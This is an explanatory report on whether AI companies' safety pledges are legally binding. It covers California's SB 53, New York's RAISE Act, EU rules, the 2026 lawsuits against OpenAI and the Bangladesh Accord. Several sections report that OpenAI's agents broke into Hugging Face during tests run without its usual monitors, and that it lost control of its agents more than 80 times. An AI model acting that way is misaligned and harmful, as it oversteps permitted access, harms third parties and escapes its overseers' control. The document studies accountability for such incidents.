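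Companies can also keep their best-known promises outside the scope of SB 53. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it dropped that policy's promise to pause. If a court accepted that the policy was separate from the compliance framework, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to justify the change. OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework. SB 53 also doesn't cover joint pledges such as the White House accord, unless a signatory copies the promises into its own framework.

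### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated amendments and signed them in March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Unlike California's law, it lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules,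 so the department could settle what counts as a material change without a new statute.

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Companies choose whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But the AI Act requires every developer of such a model to assess and reduce the model's risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. A company that leaves the code must show compliance another way.

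Of these texts, the safety chapter comes closest to requiring a diagnosis. Whenever signatories update their frameworks, they must record how and why. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they followed the framework and, where they did not, why not and what they need to do about it. These requirements cover the second, third and fourth questions for a renewed pledge. However, the code does not require signatories to publish the assessment, so the public may never see the answers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) likewise contrasts California, where developers report to the public, with Europe, where they report to regulators.

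| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| When a company changes its framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Broadly as in California | Record how and why, and give the new text to the EU's AI Office |
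| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | None evident | Yes |

The New York figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, though Hochul gave a limit of $3 million for repeat violations when she announced her deal with legislators in December 2025. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so it could stop a release that California could only penalise. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, and it does not appear to have fined a frontier developer.

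### When a false statement about safety is illegal

Older laws apply to safety promises too, whether or not a company has a framework. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. States have similar laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public.

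These laws treat a claim about the present differently from a promise about the future. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test, but its monitors are switched off, the claim is false when it is made. If the company promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety over four years and later changes its mind, a plaintiff will usually have to show that it never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept repeating the promise after abandoning it. So a company that made a sincere promise and dropped it when it became expensive may not have legally deceived anyone. General assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are also hard to challenge, because a court may dismiss them as ordinary sales talk.

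A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. They can usually win only an order to change the practice and the return of what they lost.

Securities law protects investors instead of customers. Under Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over a materially misleading statement if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. The rules are stricter for the registration statement, which a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive, and the usual protection for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. That may be why Anthropic first disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

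Under both kinds of law, a company generally takes less legal risk by saying nothing about an old pledge than by discussing it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main part of Rule 10b-5 over a statement that an omission makes misleading, but not over a pure omission. A company that never mentions its old pledge therefore gives a plaintiff weaker grounds to sue than one that gives a partial account of what went wrong. This strengthens the legal explanation for why new pledges seldom discuss old ones, and it is a reason for statutes like SB 53 to require that discussion.

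### Complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 at least twice. In February 2026, the group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

The Midas Project's September complaint was easier for outsiders to check. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. According to Forlini, OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations. If a court agreed and counted each release once, the penalty could not exceed $3 million.

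OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, pointing to its published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match the regulations. That answer is more convincing on cybersecurity, which both frameworks cover, than on loss of control, which The Midas Project says only the newer one covers. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

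A watchdog can accuse a company of violating SB 53, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have done so by early December, eleven months after the law took effect.

### The lawsuits of 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

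These are the main suits over safety promises or the break-in, and the year's proposed class action. All contain allegations the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe |
| June | Private plaintiff (*Carrier*) | OpenAI | Altman promised to do more on safety and did not |
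| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | OpenAI | Responsible for what its agents did to Hugging Face |
| 13 October | A mother and two children, as a proposed class action | OpenAI | Took children's data improperly |
| 14 October | Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Claimed to be safe while its products did harm |
| November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | No realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict |
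| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Misled the public about its safeguards and testing |

Only some of these lawsuits depend on a pledge. The proposed class action is about privacy, so it would do little to establish whether safety promises are legally binding. The suits by the eight states come closest to testing that. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of putting up a façade of safety and cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of it. OpenAI can answer that the pledge covered safety work across the company and runs until July 2027. The states would have an easier time with claims about how the products behave now.

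*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026) accuses OpenAI of not doing what Altman had promised. It quotes him as saying "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it" after a senior safety researcher complained that products had taken priority. A remark that general is weak evidence of a specific duty, but it can help persuade a jury that the company knew about the problem.

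Bonta's case relies on more specific assurances. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not run its usual monitors during the tests that led to the break-in. If Bonta can show that OpenAI was giving those assurances at the time, he can argue that it made a false claim about its present practice, which is the easiest kind to prove. That will depend largely on the exact wording and dates of its statements.

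California is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, an unusual remedy for a broken promise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the 29 September suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

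In September, Florida asked a court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models, which would be close to a compulsory pause (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). No judge appears to have granted the request.

The four nonprofits instead use the companies' own warnings against them. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the prospectus in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits may struggle to show that they lost money or property themselves. If they win partly because the companies were frank about the danger, other companies will learn to be less frank.

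The states have done something similar. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, so the most detailed account any developer has given of its failures is now evidence against the company. A lawyer can point to this example when advising the next company to stay silent. American aviation law offers one remedy. Plaintiffs suing for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, which makes it safer for everyone to help establish the cause. Legislators could similarly protect a company's published diagnosis while leaving plaintiffs free to prove the same facts from other records.

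A court case can at least reveal information that a company would not volunteer. In October Bonta revealed that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He says the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the rest of its response was mainly public material and redacted messages, so even a state with legal powers may have to fight for access.

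### The Bangladesh Accord

A contract can bind a company without a new statute, and without anyone proving that the company lied. OpenAI signed one in October 2025, a memorandum with California's attorney general that cleared the way for its corporate restructuring. One clause gave its nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation met this modest requirement more than six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, in which campaigners graded the company, called this the bare minimum because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

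The best-known case of companies turning safety promises into a contract comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building under the brands' voluntary schemes but checked working conditions, not the structure. Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year agreement that eventually included more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories.

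Independent engineers inspected the factories, and the Accord published their findings and a schedule of repairs. A brand had to help make the repairs affordable for its suppliers and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand did not meet these obligations, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the decision.

The first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. Many factories missed their repair deadlines, but factories overall had fixed about 85% of the hazards when the first agreement ended in 2018, and the figure later passed 90%. The unions used arbitration twice, in 2016, against brands they accused of not making suppliers carry out repairs. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards fixing factories.

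It is less certain that arbitration made the difference. A group of mainly North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to take a brand to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both schemes had engineers, public inspection results and buyers who could take their orders elsewhere, and these may have mattered more than the power to go to arbitration. The Accord's example may also have pushed the Alliance to do better than it would have alone.

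An AI version would need a party that, like the unions, had the right to bring a case and a reason to do it. The states, large customers or developers' own employees could fill this role, which nobody has under the White House accord. The comparison has limits, because the brands were promising to make their suppliers safer, while an AI developer would be promising to restrain itself. Engineers also knew what made a staircase safe. An AI contract would have to set terms an arbitrator could check, such as whether a company gave an evaluator the agreed access, rather than whether its model was safe.

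### The case against compulsion

Opponents of binding rules argue that a statute would freeze requirements that companies need to correct. Anthropic, for example, dropped the three-month testing schedule and sixfold safety buffer in its first policy after about a year. If a 2023 law had contained those numbers, developers might still be following them. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring a framework without prescribing its tests, and New York can adjust its rules by regulation. But that flexibility also lets a company weaken its promises almost as easily as before.

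A more serious objection is that companies will promise less if they can be fined for falling short. Under SB 53, a developer that commits to rating every model in four categories risks a violation each time it omits a rating. It could avoid that risk by writing only that it "may consider" such ratings. After the dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers, other developers could decide to leave tiers out of their commitments. Pledges are therefore likely to weaken somewhat wherever the law enforces only what companies choose to write.

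A law can meet this objection by setting a minimum. In Europe, the duty to reduce serious risks applies even to a company that promises nothing, so a company gains less by wording its pledges vaguely. The minimum can be wrong, and Europe's regulators will have to decide what protection is adequate while the science is still changing.

The complaint about premature standards seems to have had some influence in California. According to CalMatters, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety rules. The final law has no such clause. The argument for waiting was that nobody had yet agreed on what a competent audit involved, and a poor standard might become a checklist that protected companies more than the public. California also left out other stricter proposals, including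 a compulsory "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to the law firm Steptoe.

That argument is weaker now that signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, three years before the deleted clause would have applied. If they can find competent auditors now, a legal duty beginning in 2030 was not premature. Otherwise, the accord has the same problem, with no legislature or regulator to correct it.

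### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, and companies that dislike having different rules in different states have an interest in persuading it to do so. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to put a similar provision into that year's defence bill also failed.

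President Trump then tried an executive order. The order, signed on 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. No court appears to have struck down either state's law.

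Congress has not created a national duty either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither that bill nor a general pre-emption law appears to have passed by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Some of the companies support regulation. Altman called for federal regulation in September, on the day Forlini reported the alleged breaches of SB 53, and Amodei proposed legislation in November.

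The terms of a federal law would matter more to the future of pledges than whether one passes. Congress could extend California's duties to the whole country and also require companies to report what they failed to do, as in the European code. Or it could override state laws without a comparable replacement, which would end the only legal duty American developers now have to explain why they changed a safety promise.
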